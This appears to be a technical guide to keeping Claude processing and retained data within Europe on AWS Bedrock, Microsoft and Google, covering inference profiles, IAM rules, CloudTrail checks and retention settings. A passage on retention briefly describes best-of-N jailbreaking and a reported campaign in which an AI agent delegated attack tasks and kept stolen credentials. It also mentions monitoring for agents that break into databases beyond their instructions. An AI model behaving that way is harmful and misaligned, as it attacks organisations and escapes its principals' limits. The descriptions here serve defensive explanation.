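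Lamanna, who leads Microsoft's work on Copilot, announced on 5 November that this would change by the end of the year (*Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary*, 2026). He wrote that processing for existing Claude users in the EU and EFTA would move inside the boundary automatically, and that Claude would stay off there until an administrator enabled it.

Microsoft changed the default soon afterwards. Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026) reported on 14 November that Microsoft would switch Claude on for many of these customers on 9 December. erik365.blog's *Microsoft Claude Models Move to EU Data Boundary in 2026* (2026) gives the same date and links to Microsoft's notice to administrators, number MC1546438. What happens on that day depends on the organisation's current setting:

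- If nobody has chosen a setting, Microsoft turns Claude on for all users.
- If Claude is on only in the Microsoft 365 apps, Microsoft retires that option and turns Claude on for all users, unless an administrator picks another setting first.
- If an administrator has explicitly turned Claude off, it stays off.
- If Claude is already on for everyone or for selected groups, the same people keep access.

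Microsoft has fixed the date for switching Claude on, but not for moving its processing into the boundary. Lamanna promised the move by the end of 2026, and the later notices give December as its start. An organisation could therefore have Claude switched on for days or weeks before its processing moves to Europe. An administrator who can't accept that should select "No users" before 9 December and turn Claude on once Microsoft confirms that the move is complete.

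Citing The Register, Constantin (2026) reported in *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December* that Microsoft would also switch Claude on for UK customers who had made no choice. The United Kingdom is outside the EU Data Boundary, and Anthropic processes those customers' data in the United States. A company with offices in Dublin and London might need different settings for each office if they have separate Microsoft accounts.

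The European promise has other limits. Some customers pay Microsoft to keep stored data in a particular country, but Lamanna promised only that Claude's processing would stay somewhere in the EU or EFTA. Models such as Fable 5 also have a separate setting, which Microsoft leaves off by default because Anthropic stores data from them outside Microsoft's agreement with the customer.

Copilot is also a finished product. Companies can build agents in Copilot Studio, but a hospital that wants Claude inside its own patient-record software will probably need Bedrock or Google.

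### Comparing the routes

Eligible customers of ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, OpenAI's plans for large organisations and universities, can store conversations and files in the European Economic Area and Switzerland and have the models run there too, according to OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*. Anthropic has no equivalent in its own API or apps. The inference option covers only work on GPUs, the chips that run the model, so text extraction from an uploaded PDF may still happen elsewhere. Customers who buy ChatGPT Enterprise through AWS Marketplace can store data in Europe but can confine inference only to the United States.

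A company that is building its own software and must keep requests in Europe can realistically choose between Bedrock and the Google-managed version. It will often choose the cloud it already has a contract with, as long as that cloud offers the right model and can keep requests in Europe. Copilot could suit a company that mainly wants Claude for office work, once Microsoft has moved the processing. The routes that Anthropic runs make more sense for data that is allowed to leave Europe, because they offer the newest models and features.

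The table shows the position in early December 2026. "Worldwide" means that a request may run in Europe but the customer can't require it.

| Route | Who runs Claude | Data processor | Where requests may run | Where data is stored | Can the customer set a European limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API | Anthropic | Anthropic | Worldwide or US only | United States | No |
| Anthropic's apps for business | Anthropic | Anthropic | Worldwide, or US only for some customers | No European option advertised | No, though Cowork can use Bedrock or Vertex |
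| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic | Worldwide or US only | Possibly outside AWS, with no European option | No |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | One Region, the EU or worldwide, depending on the model | Chosen geography with a regional endpoint | Yes, for models such as Opus 5 but not Fable 5.1 |
| Google Cloud, Google managed | Google | Presumably Google | Chosen region or worldwide | Chosen geography with a regional endpoint | Yes, for some models |
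| Google Cloud, Anthropic managed | Anthropic | Presumably Anthropic | Worldwide or US only | Confirm with Anthropic | No |
| Microsoft Foundry, hosted on Azure | Anthropic | Anthropic | Worldwide or US only | Prompts and answers on Azure, other records with Anthropic | No, "coming soon" |
| Microsoft Foundry, hosted on Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Worldwide | Confirm with Anthropic | No |
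| Microsoft Copilot, EU and EFTA customers | Anthropic, as Microsoft's subprocessor | Microsoft | Mainly the US before the move, the EU and EFTA after it | EU and EFTA, except for models such as Fable 5 | Automatic once Microsoft completes the move |

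## Keeping requests inside Europe or a single country on Amazon Bedrock

On Amazon Bedrock, the prefix on a model's name determines where AWS may process a request. A request from Paris to `eu.anthropic.claude-opus-5` stays inside the EU, but AWS may process a request to `global.anthropic.claude-opus-5` anywhere in the world. The model and the web address are the same in both cases, so the wrong prefix is easy to use and hard to notice. A company that must keep its requests in Europe needs an access rule that blocks names with the wrong prefix, and it needs to check the logs to see where AWS processed each request.

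### The path of one request

Suppose the insurer in Lyon sends a claimant's letter to AWS's Paris Region and asks Claude Opus 5 to summarise it. AWS's *Supported Regions and models for inference profiles* would call Paris the source Region and any Region to which Bedrock may pass the request a destination Region.

The insurer's software specifies the inference profile `eu.anthropic.claude-opus-5`. If Bedrock picks Stockholm from that profile's list of regions, a machine there writes the summary, which goes back to Lyon through Paris. AWS says in *Unlocking AI flexibility in Europe* that it encrypts this traffic and keeps it on its own network.

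AWS records each call in CloudTrail, its log of activity in a customer's account, and keeps those records in Paris. Each entry shows who made the call, when, and which model they used, but leaves out the letter and the summary. Customers who want the full text can turn on model invocation logging, which is off by default and also keeps its records in the source Region.

For some models, AWS keeps copies of prompts and answers in the destination Region to detect abuse. The insurer's letter could therefore remain in Stockholm, or in the United States if the software had used the Global profile. AWS's older post *Unlocking AI flexibility in Switzerland* says that text exists only in memory in the destination Region, but that can't be relied on for models that require this storage.

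Some AWS Regions are off until a customer enables them. If a profile includes one of these Regions, Bedrock can send requests there even when the customer has left it off, and may store text there for abuse detection.

### Where the EU profile can send a request

The card for Opus 5 gives these destinations, with the Region codes that also appear in the logs.

| Source Region | Possible destinations on the EU profile |
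|---|---|
| Any of the six EU Regions | Frankfurt (`eu-central-1`), Ireland (`eu-west-1`), Milan (`eu-south-1`), Paris (`eu-west-3`), Spain (`eu-south-2`), Stockholm (`eu-north-1`) |
| London (`eu-west-2`) | The same six, plus London |
| Zurich (`eu-central-2`) | The same six, plus Zurich |

London and Zurich can therefore each be both source and destination, but only for their own requests.

The list of Regions depends on the source Region, so AWS tells customers to run `GetInferenceProfile` from the Region they will use. The list to use is in the response's `models` field. In AWS's Zurich example, the written description names six Regions, but the `models` field lists seven, including Zurich.

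### Choosing between Global, EU Geo and In-Region inference

Global inference guarantees nothing about location, but it is the only option that covers every current Claude model Bedrock sells in Europe.

EU Geo inference keeps a request from an EU Region in the EU, and it limits customers' choice less than it used to. By 1 November, AWS had listed it for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 in all eight European Regions. Customers who use it mainly give up the Fable models and spare capacity outside Europe.

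In-Region inference guarantees that requests stay in a single Region, but it limits model choice and capacity much more. On the same November list, Opus 5.5 had this option in Europe only in London, and Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 didn't have it anywhere in Europe.

The older In-Region options for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Ireland and Sweden also require the `bedrock-mantle` endpoint, which AWS used to recommend to new users. AWS's *Inference endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* now recommends `bedrock-runtime`, but a team in Dublin that switched to it would lose In-Region inference for Opus 5. If the team stayed on `bedrock-mantle`, it couldn't use Guardrails, Bedrock's filters for harmful content and personal data.

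AWS recommends the EU profile to customers who only need their requests to stay within the EU. Before accepting the limits of In-Region inference, a company should ask whoever wrote its requirement whether it really applies to a single country. A rule that "data must stay in Germany" is often written with storage in mind, and Bedrock can keep logs in Frankfurt while the EU profile handles the computing. If the rule also covers computing, no current Claude model in Bedrock's ordinary German Region meets it.

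### A customer that needed London only

In August 2026, AWS's *Enforcing data residency with single-Region Claude Code on Amazon Bedrock* described a customer, a global organisation with headquarters in the United States, that wanted its engineers to use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Its compliance team set a stricter requirement than most. AWS had to process every prompt and answer in London, so Bedrock couldn't receive requests there and pass them on elsewhere.

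AWS's staff first tried `bedrock-mantle`, which was the newer and simpler route at the time. It would have worked in Ireland once the engineers set a few options in Claude Code. In London, it offered only EU and Global routing, so Bedrock could have processed the requests in Frankfurt or Paris.

They went back to `bedrock-runtime`, where London had In-Region inference for two models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. But when Claude Code called either model by its plain name, Bedrock returned an error message that on-demand throughput wasn't supported and that the user should try again with an inference profile. The ready-made profiles all began with `eu.` or `global.`, so using one would have sent the requests out of London.

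The solution was an application inference profile, which the customer creates. AWS's staff made one for each model, copying the settings from the London version of the model. Bedrock returned an identifier for each profile, and the engineers entered those identifiers in Claude Code in place of the model names. This met Bedrock's requirement for a profile, and each profile listed London as the only location.

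This took about five extra minutes per model, and the profiles themselves are free. The customer named one of them "claude-code-opus-london", but the name doesn't prove where requests go. A profile copied from the `eu.` profile could have the same name and would still route across the EU, so an auditor should look up the destinations with GetInferenceProfile.

The main drawback was the limited choice of models. By August, Anthropic had released Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, but none could run on London machines alone. AWS guarantees Opus 4.6 only until 5 February 2027, so the customer would soon have had to look for a replacement.

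By 1 November, AWS offered In-Region inference in London for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5, both through `bedrock-runtime`. A British company following the August instructions should keep the method but use one of these models instead of the older one. According to AWS's general documentation, using the plain model name requests In-Region inference, so the company could try that first and create an application profile if the same error appears.

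The original obstacle remains. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* still listed only Global and EU routing for London in late November. AWS's card for Opus 5 lists neither on `bedrock-mantle`, and it is the better source because AWS runs the endpoint.

### Whether the access rule is enough

The customer also needed to stop engineers from changing the settings. AWS's permission system, IAM, lets an administrator attach conditions to what each person or program may do. The August policy allows calls to Claude only if `aws:RequestedRegion` is `eu-west-2`, the code for London.

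On an ordinary call, that value is the Region the software sent the request to. If AWS checked nothing else, an engineer could satisfy the rule by sending a request to London with the `eu.` profile, and the request could still be processed in Frankfurt.

To use a geographic profile, the caller needs permission for the profile, for the model in the source Region and for the model in every destination Region. In an example from AWS, an organisation blocks every Region except Northern Virginia, and its requests on the US profile fail when Bedrock tries to send them to Ohio or Oregon. Elsewhere in its documentation, AWS warns that the request fails if any destination is blocked. Either way, the request can't reach a blocked Region. Under the first description, however, a test might succeed because Bedrock happened to choose the permitted Region, so one successful call doesn't mean the block isn't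 working.

Global profiles work differently. AWS's *Global cross-Region inference* explains that when Bedrock checks permission for the destination, it sets `aws:RequestedRegion` to "unspecified" and leaves out the actual Region. Whether the rule stops a Global request therefore depends on how the administrator wrote it:

| Request | Rule that allows London | Rule that denies everything except London | Rule that denies a list of unwanted Regions |
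|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to Virginia | Blocks it, unless another policy allows it | Blocks it | Blocks it if Virginia is on the list |
| Sent to London with the EU profile | Blocks it, unless another policy allows it | Blocks processing outside London | Blocks it only if an EU destination is on the list |
| Sent to London with the Global profile | Blocks it, unless another policy allows it | Blocks it | Lets it through, unless "unspecified" is on the list |

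The August policy is of the first kind. IAM adds permissions together, so a rule that allows London can't take away what another rule grants. If an engineer's role also has `AmazonBedrockFullAccess`, a ready-made AWS policy, the engineer can probably use the EU and Global profiles despite the London condition. The August policy also lists the exact profiles and models that engineers may use, all of them in London. This list restricts access as much as the condition does, but another rule can still grant access to profiles and models that aren't on it.

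A rule that denies everything except the approved Region is safer, because in IAM a denial overrides any permission. For London it could look like this:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": [
    "bedrock:InvokeModel*",
    "bedrock:CreateModelInvocationJob",
    "bedrock-mantle:CreateInference"
  ],
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringNotEquals": { "aws:RequestedRegion": "eu-west-2" }
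  }
}
```

The first action covers ordinary requests, the second covers large batches, and the third covers the newer endpoint. The third is easy to forget, but a rule that names only `bedrock:` actions doesn't restrict `bedrock-mantle`.

A company that accepts processing anywhere in the EU can replace `eu-west-2` with the codes of the six EU Regions. This allows the EU profile and blocks the US and Global profiles. An administrator can apply the rule to every account in the organisation as a service control policy, which is better than relying on each team to add it.

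The company can also name the profile it has approved, and AWS suggests using the `bedrock:InferenceProfileArn` condition to do so. AWS re:Post's *implementing cross region inference with amazon bedrock* gives a Frankfurt example where a role may use one of Amazon's own models only through its `eu.` profile. On `bedrock-mantle`, a policy attached to a developer's role can restrict the Region but not the model, according to the August post. However, Anthropic's page describes a role limited to particular models on the same endpoint, so a company that needs to restrict models there should test whether it can.

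Many organisations block Regions they don't use. When this breaks Bedrock, they usually add an exception, which can undo the restriction on where requests go. The example policy in AWS's *Enable Amazon Bedrock cross-Region inference in multi-account environments* denies all services in certain Regions but allows Bedrock's cross-Region requests. For Global profiles, AWS suggests adding "unspecified" to the permitted values. If an administrator does that so one team can try Fable 5.1, everyone under the same policy may be able to use Global profiles, unless another rule limits which profiles they can use.

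Three kinds of request are enough for a basic test of the London rule. A request through the London application profile should succeed, and one through the `global.` profile should fail with an access error. A request through the `eu.` profile should either fail or run in London. The tester should repeat this last request several times.

### Checking the logs

The August post recommends three checks in CloudTrail. Every entry's `awsRegion` field should match the approved Region, the same search in every other Region should find nothing, and every refused call should be a deliberate test. The checks are worth doing, but the first two don't show where AWS processed a request.

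CloudTrail records a cross-Region call only in the source Region, and `awsRegion` names that Region. If an engineer in London used the EU profile and Bedrock sent the request to Frankfurt, `awsRegion` would still be London, and a search in Frankfurt would not find the call. AWS published a log entry in which `awsRegion` is `eu-central-2` (Zurich), but a second field, `inferenceRegion`, shows that the model ran in `eu-south-2` (Spain).

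For a London-only customer, these are the fields that matter on `bedrock-runtime`:

| Field | What it shows | What the customer should find |
|---|---|---|
| `awsRegion` | The Region that received the request | `eu-west-2` |
| `modelId` | The model or profile the software named | The London application profile, with no `eu.` or `global.` |
| `inferenceRegion` | The Region where the model ran | `eu-west-2` |
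| `errorCode` | Why AWS refused a call | `AccessDenied`, only for deliberate tests |

The `inferenceRegion` field can appear in two places. In the Zurich example, it is in the main entry, under `additionalEventData`. When Claude sends its answer bit by bit, as it usually does in chat programs, CloudTrail writes a second entry after the answer is complete. AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* shows the field there too, under `serviceEventDetails`. A search should cover both places but count the two entries as one request. The second entry can be identified by its `eventType`, `AwsServiceEvent`.

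AWS's sample of a correct London entry has no `inferenceRegion`, so a missing field doesn't prove that something went wrong. An auditor shouldn't treat it as a pass either, but should take the profile from `modelId` and look up its destinations.

The search in the August post is also too narrow because it matches only calls named `InvokeModel`. Bedrock also logs `InvokeModelWithResponseStream`, `Converse` and `ConverseStream`. Claude Code needs permission for `InvokeModelWithResponseStream`, so the search could miss much of what the engineers do. Searching for all calls from the source `bedrock.amazonaws.com` avoids the problem.

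If that search finds nothing, the software may be using another account, Region or endpoint. The post suggests that logging may be off, but this is unlikely on `bedrock-runtime`, because CloudTrail records all four calls by default and keeps them for 90 days. Customers who need the records for longer have to set up a trail, which saves the records to storage.

AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail* explains that the `bedrock-mantle` endpoint records requests to Claude as `CreateInference`, in a category that CloudTrail doesn't log by default and charges extra for. The entries list `bedrock-mantle.amazonaws.com` as their source, so a search for ordinary Bedrock calls misses them even when logging is on. An Irish company that uses In-Region inference should turn this logging on before its first real request, because CloudTrail can't log earlier requests retroactively.

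If logging was on, a search that finds nothing in the other Regions shows that nobody using that account sent a request directly to those Regions during the period searched. It can't rule out that Bedrock passed a London request to another Region, that someone used a different account, or that the software used the other endpoint. Even a complete set of logs is AWS's own record of where it ran the model, which customers can't independently check.

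### Common failures

Copied sample code can send requests outside Europe. The sample code on AWS's card for Opus 5 uses `global.anthropic.claude-opus-5`, and Anthropic's *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (Opus 4.6 and earlier)* uses the Global profile for Opus 4.6. A developer in Frankfurt who copies either one will probably change the Region but not the model name. The code will still work, but Bedrock may process the requests in Ohio. The signs are `global.` in `modelId` and, eventually, an `inferenceRegion` outside Europe. If a deny rule is in place, the developer gets an access error on the first request instead.

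**When a model has no In-Region option**, developers see the error from the London case, which advises using an inference profile. A developer in a hurry will add `eu.` or `global.` to the model name to clear the error. It's worth telling developers in advance what this message means and whom to ask.

Claude Code can use several models in one session. In its August instructions, AWS chose an Opus, a Sonnet and a Haiku model for Ireland, but only an Opus and a Sonnet model for London, because Haiku had no In-Region option there. If Claude Code then tries to use a default Haiku model, the access rule should refuse it, which may explain unexpected `AccessDenied` entries from an engineer's normal work. AWS recommends a centrally managed settings file, so that engineers don't each configure the models themselves.

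Engineers can configure Claude Code to use both endpoints in the same session. It then chooses the endpoint based on the format of the model name, so switching models can also change which log contains the request. Someone who checks only `bedrock-runtime` will miss some of the activity and may not realize it.

Classmethod's *If you're using Bedrock in a Control Tower environment* shows AWS refusing a request because a service control policy denied access to the model in `us-east-2`, a Region the user hadn't chosen. A European company might see the same error for Milan or Spain after it moves to the EU profile. Permitting all six destinations for Bedrock fixes the problem. Removing the Region rule altogether would also work, but it would permit Global requests too.

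**Connected tools.** Claude can ask the customer's software to run a command, open a web page or look something up, and the software returns the result. Suppose a hospital in Paris uses the EU profile correctly but also connects Claude to an American search service. If Claude puts a patient's diagnosis into a search query, the hospital's software will send that query to the United States, even though every Bedrock entry in CloudTrail shows processing in the EU. The access rule does not affect this traffic either. The hospital would have to look for it in its own network logs, and should decide which tools Claude may use before connecting any.

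Once a company turns on model invocation logging, Bedrock saves full prompts and answers in the source Region. A company that collects all its logs in one American archive will also be sending that data out of Europe itself.

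## Data retention and safety review on the most capable models

AWS doesn't keep prompts or answers for most Claude models on Amazon Bedrock, but for the Fable models it keeps both for up to 30 days, and its staff may read some of them. A European customer who moves from Opus to Fable accepts this retention and possible review, in addition to giving up control over where the model runs.

### What Bedrock normally keeps

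According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, Bedrock doesn't store customers' prompts and answers, share them with model providers, or use them for training. AWS runs each provider's models in separate accounts that the provider can't enter, so Anthropic can't see what Bedrock customers ask Claude. Under a rule AWS calls "zero operator access", its own staff can't see the content either.

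AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes an exception that covers every model. If automated checks find an image that appears to show child sexual abuse, AWS may store it, review it and report it to the authorities.

Cross-Region requests don't normally leave a copy in the destination Region, as AWS's *Securing Amazon Bedrock cross-Region inference* confirms.

AWS's promise that nothing has changed for Claude models "released before Claude Fable 5" doesn't cover Opus 5, which came out later. But Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits the new rules to a list of models that doesn't include Opus 5, and AWS requires human review only for the Fable models. A customer can also check by querying the `bedrock-mantle` endpoint for the model's `allowed_modes`, the retention settings under which it will run. If these include `none`, AWS stores nothing.

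AWS's *Data retention* describes four settings, from strictest to most permissive:

| Setting | What the customer allows |
|---|---|
| `none` | AWS writes no prompts or answers to lasting storage |
| `default` | The model's own rule applies, and AWS may keep data but not share it with the model's maker |
| `aws_review` | AWS may keep data, and its staff may read it, if the model requires this |
| `provider_data_share` | Formerly, AWS could also share data with the model's maker; now the effect is the same as `aws_review` |

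A permissive setting allows data retention but doesn't require it for every model. Opus 4.8 accepts `none`, so AWS keeps nothing from it even in an account set to `aws_review`.

A company that can't accept any retention should choose `none`. Bedrock then refuses requests to models that require retention. An administrator can use a rule covering both `bedrock` and `bedrock-mantle`, like the one for Regions, to stop anyone in the organisation from choosing another setting. The rule won't undo a change somebody has already made, so it's best to check the existing settings first.

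### How the rules changed with Fable

Anthropic calls models "Covered Models" if they are much more capable than earlier ones and more dangerous if misused. By December 2026, these were Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 and the corresponding Mythos models. On every platform, the basic rule for Covered Models is 30 days of data retention by default, with automated safety checks on the stored data.

When Fable 5 launched on 9 June, Bedrock customers had to choose the `provider_data_share` setting to use it. This let AWS send their prompts and answers to Anthropic, which required 30 days of retention and human review. AWS warned in its launch post that the data "will leave AWS's data and security boundary".

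On 1 September, AWS began requiring Fable 5.1 customers to choose `aws_review`, under which AWS keeps the data itself and Amazon's staff carry out any human review. Fable 5.2 has the same requirement, and AWS now applies it to Fable 5.

| | Fable 5 at launch | Fable 5.1 and 5.2, and Fable 5 now |
|---|---|---|
| Required setting | `provider_data_share` | `aws_review` |
| Who receives the retained data | Anthropic | AWS only |
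| Who may review it | Anthropic | AWS |
| How long | 30 days | Up to 30 days |

AWS's documents are inconsistent about which requests its staff may read. The abuse detection page limits human review to traffic that an automated classifier has flagged, while the data retention page allows it for "any request". The abuse detection page also leaves out Fable 5.2, so it may be out of date. Until AWS clarifies this, the safer assumption for customers is that its staff may read any Fable request.

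AWS gives the retention limit as "up to 30 days", while Anthropic's general policy is to keep data for at least 30 days, and longer if there is a safety investigation or a legal duty to keep it. A bank that plans to promise its clients deletion after 30 days should ask AWS whether those exceptions apply on Bedrock.

AWS also words its promise about Anthropic cautiously, saying that sharing content with model makers "is not supported today". Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* have included a clause that lets Anthropic retain and review data from Covered Models, including data from customers who use them through a cloud platform. The clause overrides any earlier promise of zero data retention. A buyer should check whether it is still in force, because it permits more than AWS currently does. AWS recommends that customers who chose `provider_data_share` in June switch to `aws_review`, though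 they don't have to. Switching is a sensible precaution, because customers who keep the old setting will already have agreed to sharing if AWS ever resumes it.

According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, retained data stays with the cloud provider on Bedrock and Google's cloud, but Anthropic holds it on Claude Platform on AWS. Anthropic's staff can't normally read it there. If an automated system flags something, a small group of approved reviewers can get access, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

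On Anthropic's own platform, zero data retention isn't available in any workspace that can use a Covered Model. To keep zero retention for its other work, a company needs a separate workspace for Fable, or a separate Azure subscription if it uses Microsoft Foundry.

### Why Anthropic wants the data kept

Anthropic argues that some misuse can be detected only by looking across many requests. One example is "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request until one gets past the safeguards. A filter that doesn't retain requests after checking them can't detect that the same person is making repeated attempts.

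Larger operations, such as spying or extortion campaigns, are even harder to detect because the attacker can divide the work into small tasks that look like ordinary programming and spread them over several accounts. If the attacker has stolen an employee's login, the requests come from a legitimate customer's account. Anthropic says it has to compare behaviour over time and between accounts to detect such campaigns, which requires keeping the data for a while.

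There is some evidence that such attacks happen. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a case from Anthropic's September threat report, an operation that targeted roughly 50 organisations. An AI agent passed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. The case supports Anthropic's claim that checking requests one at a time isn't enough, but it doesn't show that 30 days is the right retention period or how many attacks retention would stop.

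OpenAI accepts much of this argument. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was testing a way to look for patterns across related requests without seeing customers' prompts and answers. The data could stay on the customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI could store it under encryption keys the customer controls. OpenAI would receive only a narrow safety signal.

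On Bedrock, AWS keeps only flagged traffic for most OpenAI models but all traffic for Fable. This exposes more customer data, but it follows from Anthropic's argument, because a campaign made of harmless-looking requests might never trigger a flag.

Anthropic denies that the policy is a way to collect training data. It says it has never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission and never will. Many customers would have objected anyway because they didn't want anyone else to hold their data.

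### What regulated customers objected to

The June rule undid Bedrock's promise to keep data inside AWS, which many companies had relied on to approve the service. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* explains that Bedrock had passed purchasing, legal review and security questionnaires because of this promise. With Fable 5, Anthropic also had access to the data, so customers would have to revise contracts, update their lists of subprocessors and reconsider the legal basis for each use.

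Cloud security researcher Chris Farris made the harshest criticism in Securosis' *AWS destroyed the value proposition for Bedrock*. He saw AWS as a neutral party between customers and model makers, and thought Bedrock had little advantage over buying from Anthropic directly once Anthropic received the data anyway. He also pointed out that the US government could demand the data from Anthropic because it is an American company. AWS is American too, so keeping the data within AWS only partly addresses this concern.

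Farris also objected to how AWS introduced the rule. Customers could turn on data sharing as soon as the models launched, and security teams had no advance notice. AWS provided a way to block sharing across an organisation but mentioned it only in a subsection of the documentation.

InfoQ quotes a German practitioner on Reddit who called the rule "a deal breaker" and expected many other European companies to agree. Another commenter handled American health data and needed a contract called a business associate agreement with any company that received it. His organisation used Bedrock because it had such an agreement with AWS, but he didn't know whether it could get one with Anthropic for this purpose.

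Human review posed a further problem for banks, law firms and drug companies, because strict rules limit who may see data that is legally privileged, could move share prices or concerns the safety of a medicine. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, many of these companies accepted human review of alerts but wanted their own staff to do it. They also disliked having another company hold sensitive data, since they would have to notify their own customers and amend contracts.

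CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* goes further and reports that such companies couldn't adopt the models because storing the data violates the GDPR. That is too broad, since the GDPR regulates storage but doesn't ban it.

The switch to `aws_review` dealt with the objection to sharing data with Anthropic, but it didn't help customers who wanted no copy retained or who couldn't let an outsider read one.

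### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) as its answer to these customers, more than 100 of whom had helped design it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that eight members of a group of large financial institutions spent months on questions such as who would hold the data and the keys, and when a person could look at the data.

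With EFS, the customer stores its prompts and answers in its own cloud account, which on AWS means in a bucket (a storage container) in Amazon's S3 service. The customer controls the encryption keys, access rules and audit logs. Once the data is in the bucket, neither Anthropic nor the cloud provider keeps a copy.

Automated systems then search a rolling window of this data for signs of serious misuse, such as the use of stolen logins or attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons. They can also detect an agent that goes beyond its instructions and breaks into an internal database. On Bedrock, AWS runs the monitoring and the data stays within AWS's environment.

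If the system finds something suspicious, it creates a "Safety Case", an alert for the customer's security team. The alert contains no prompts or answers, so the team can load it into its usual monitoring software without spreading confidential text. The team then decides what to do. Anthropic's usage policy and the filters that check incoming requests still apply.

Customers turn on their own storage, their own encryption keys and fully automated review separately, so a bank that turns on only the storage may still have its data reviewed by people at the provider.

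Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, and the price of Claude stays the same, but the cloud provider bills the customer for storing, reading, writing and transferring the data. Anthropic doesn't estimate the total. It will depend on how much text the customer sends, so a company that runs coding agents all day will pay more than one that summarises a few letters.

Before Anthropic's announcement, Popular AI (2026) objected in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* that moving a mandatory copy to the customer's cloud isn't the same as having no copy. This is a fair criticism of Anthropic's claim that EFS offers the privacy of zero data retention. The provider keeps nothing, but the customer must protect a store of sensitive conversations that it may not have wanted.

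#### How far the rollout has got

EFS was in public beta by late November. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on the 23rd that business customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. Two days later, Pogorelec reported that EFS was supported on Bedrock, Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic's own platform and Google Cloud, with Microsoft Foundry to follow.

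Customers can apply through Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, but Anthropic checks whether they are eligible and doesn't guarantee access. Bedrock customers can also ask their AWS account team.

Eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention, meaning that nobody keeps a copy of their data. AWS offers this until 31 December 2026, though Anthropic can change or withdraw the arrangement earlier. It covers only internal use, so a bank could let its analysts use Fable this way but could not put it in an app for account holders.

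AWS approves zero retention separately for each account and model. After approval, `none` appears in that model's `allowed_modes`. This is worth checking before anyone sends confidential data, because EFS eligibility alone doesn't change the setting.

AWS plans to resume 30-day retention when the interim arrangement ends. Customers who want the data in their own bucket from January should have EFS working before then.

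### Whether the stored data can stay in the EU

Under the standard rule, a European customer can't ensure that retained data stays in the EU. AWS stores the data where the model ran, which could be Ohio with Fable 5.1's Global inference.

EFS may solve this, because customers normally choose a Region when they create an S3 bucket, so a company could pick Frankfurt or Ireland. But neither Anthropic nor AWS has publicly confirmed that EFS works with a bucket in any EU Region, or with a bucket in a different Region from the machine that ran the model.

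Even if the bucket is in Frankfurt, some of the data might leave the Region. Anthropic lists transfer fees among the possible costs, and cloud providers often charge these when data leaves a Region. The monitoring system may therefore read the bucket from outside Frankfurt. Pogorelec's statement that the data stays within the provider's environment doesn't rule this out, since AWS's environment is global.

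A European buyer should ask AWS in writing which Region the bucket can be in, where the monitoring runs, and where the data is held before it reaches the bucket. The answers won't change where Claude processes the original request.

### A bank that has confined Claude to Ireland

Suppose a bank in Dublin uses Opus 5 to review loan files. It has chosen In-Region inference, blocked every Region except Ireland with an access rule, and set retention to `none`. The bank has told its risk committee that Claude processes the files in Ireland and that nobody keeps a copy. Its analysts now want to use Fable 5.1 for the most complicated loans.

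If a developer just changes the model name to `global.anthropic.claude-fable-5-1`, the request will fail. The access rule blocks Global inference, and the retention setting blocks the model because AWS requires `aws_review` for it. The bank has to loosen both controls to use Fable.

A customer has to change the retention setting in Ireland, because the setting applies only to the Region where the customer makes it. Classmethod had already set up data retention and tested Fable 5 successfully from Virginia, but its call from Tokyo failed in July, probably because the setting there was still `default`. The firm couldn't confirm the cause.

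In June, AWS advised customers to isolate Fable in its own Bedrock project, a subdivision of an account. That doesn't work for this bank, because projects exist only on `bedrock-mantle`, and Fable 5.1 isn't available on that endpoint in Europe. A separate AWS account would be safer, because the bank could make the exceptions there without changing the rules for its loan files.

The table compares what the bank can promise in each case. The last two columns assume that it qualifies for EFS.

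| Assurance | Opus 5 in Ireland | Fable 5.1, standard rule | Fable 5.1, interim zero retention | Fable 5.1 with EFS fully turned on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude processes the file in Ireland | Yes | No | No | No |
| Nobody keeps a copy for safety monitoring | Yes | No, AWS keeps one for up to 30 days | Yes, until 31 December | No, the bank keeps one |
| Any such copy stays in Ireland | No copy | No | No copy | Not confirmed |
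| AWS staff can't read the file | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic doesn't receive the file | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The fourth row leaves aside AWS's checks for child abuse images, which apply to every model.

In every case, AWS still runs the service, the bank's own CloudTrail records and any full-text logs stay in Ireland, and Opus 5 requests in the original account don't change. But an auditor who sees only the Irish logs could miss a copy in Ohio, because AWS keeps it separately for abuse detection.

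If the risk committee mainly cares who can read the files, EFS could be enough. If it requires processing in Ireland, EFS won't help, and the loan files will have to stay on Opus 5. The analysts could still use Fable in the separate account for public material, such as companies' published financial statements.

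## What hosting in Europe settles in law and what it does not

If a Dublin bank uses Claude to process its loan files in Ireland, most of the rules on sending personal data abroad don't apply. A German company could use the same setup to keep its tax records inside the EU. But American courts could still order AWS to hand over the bank's files, because AWS is an American company.

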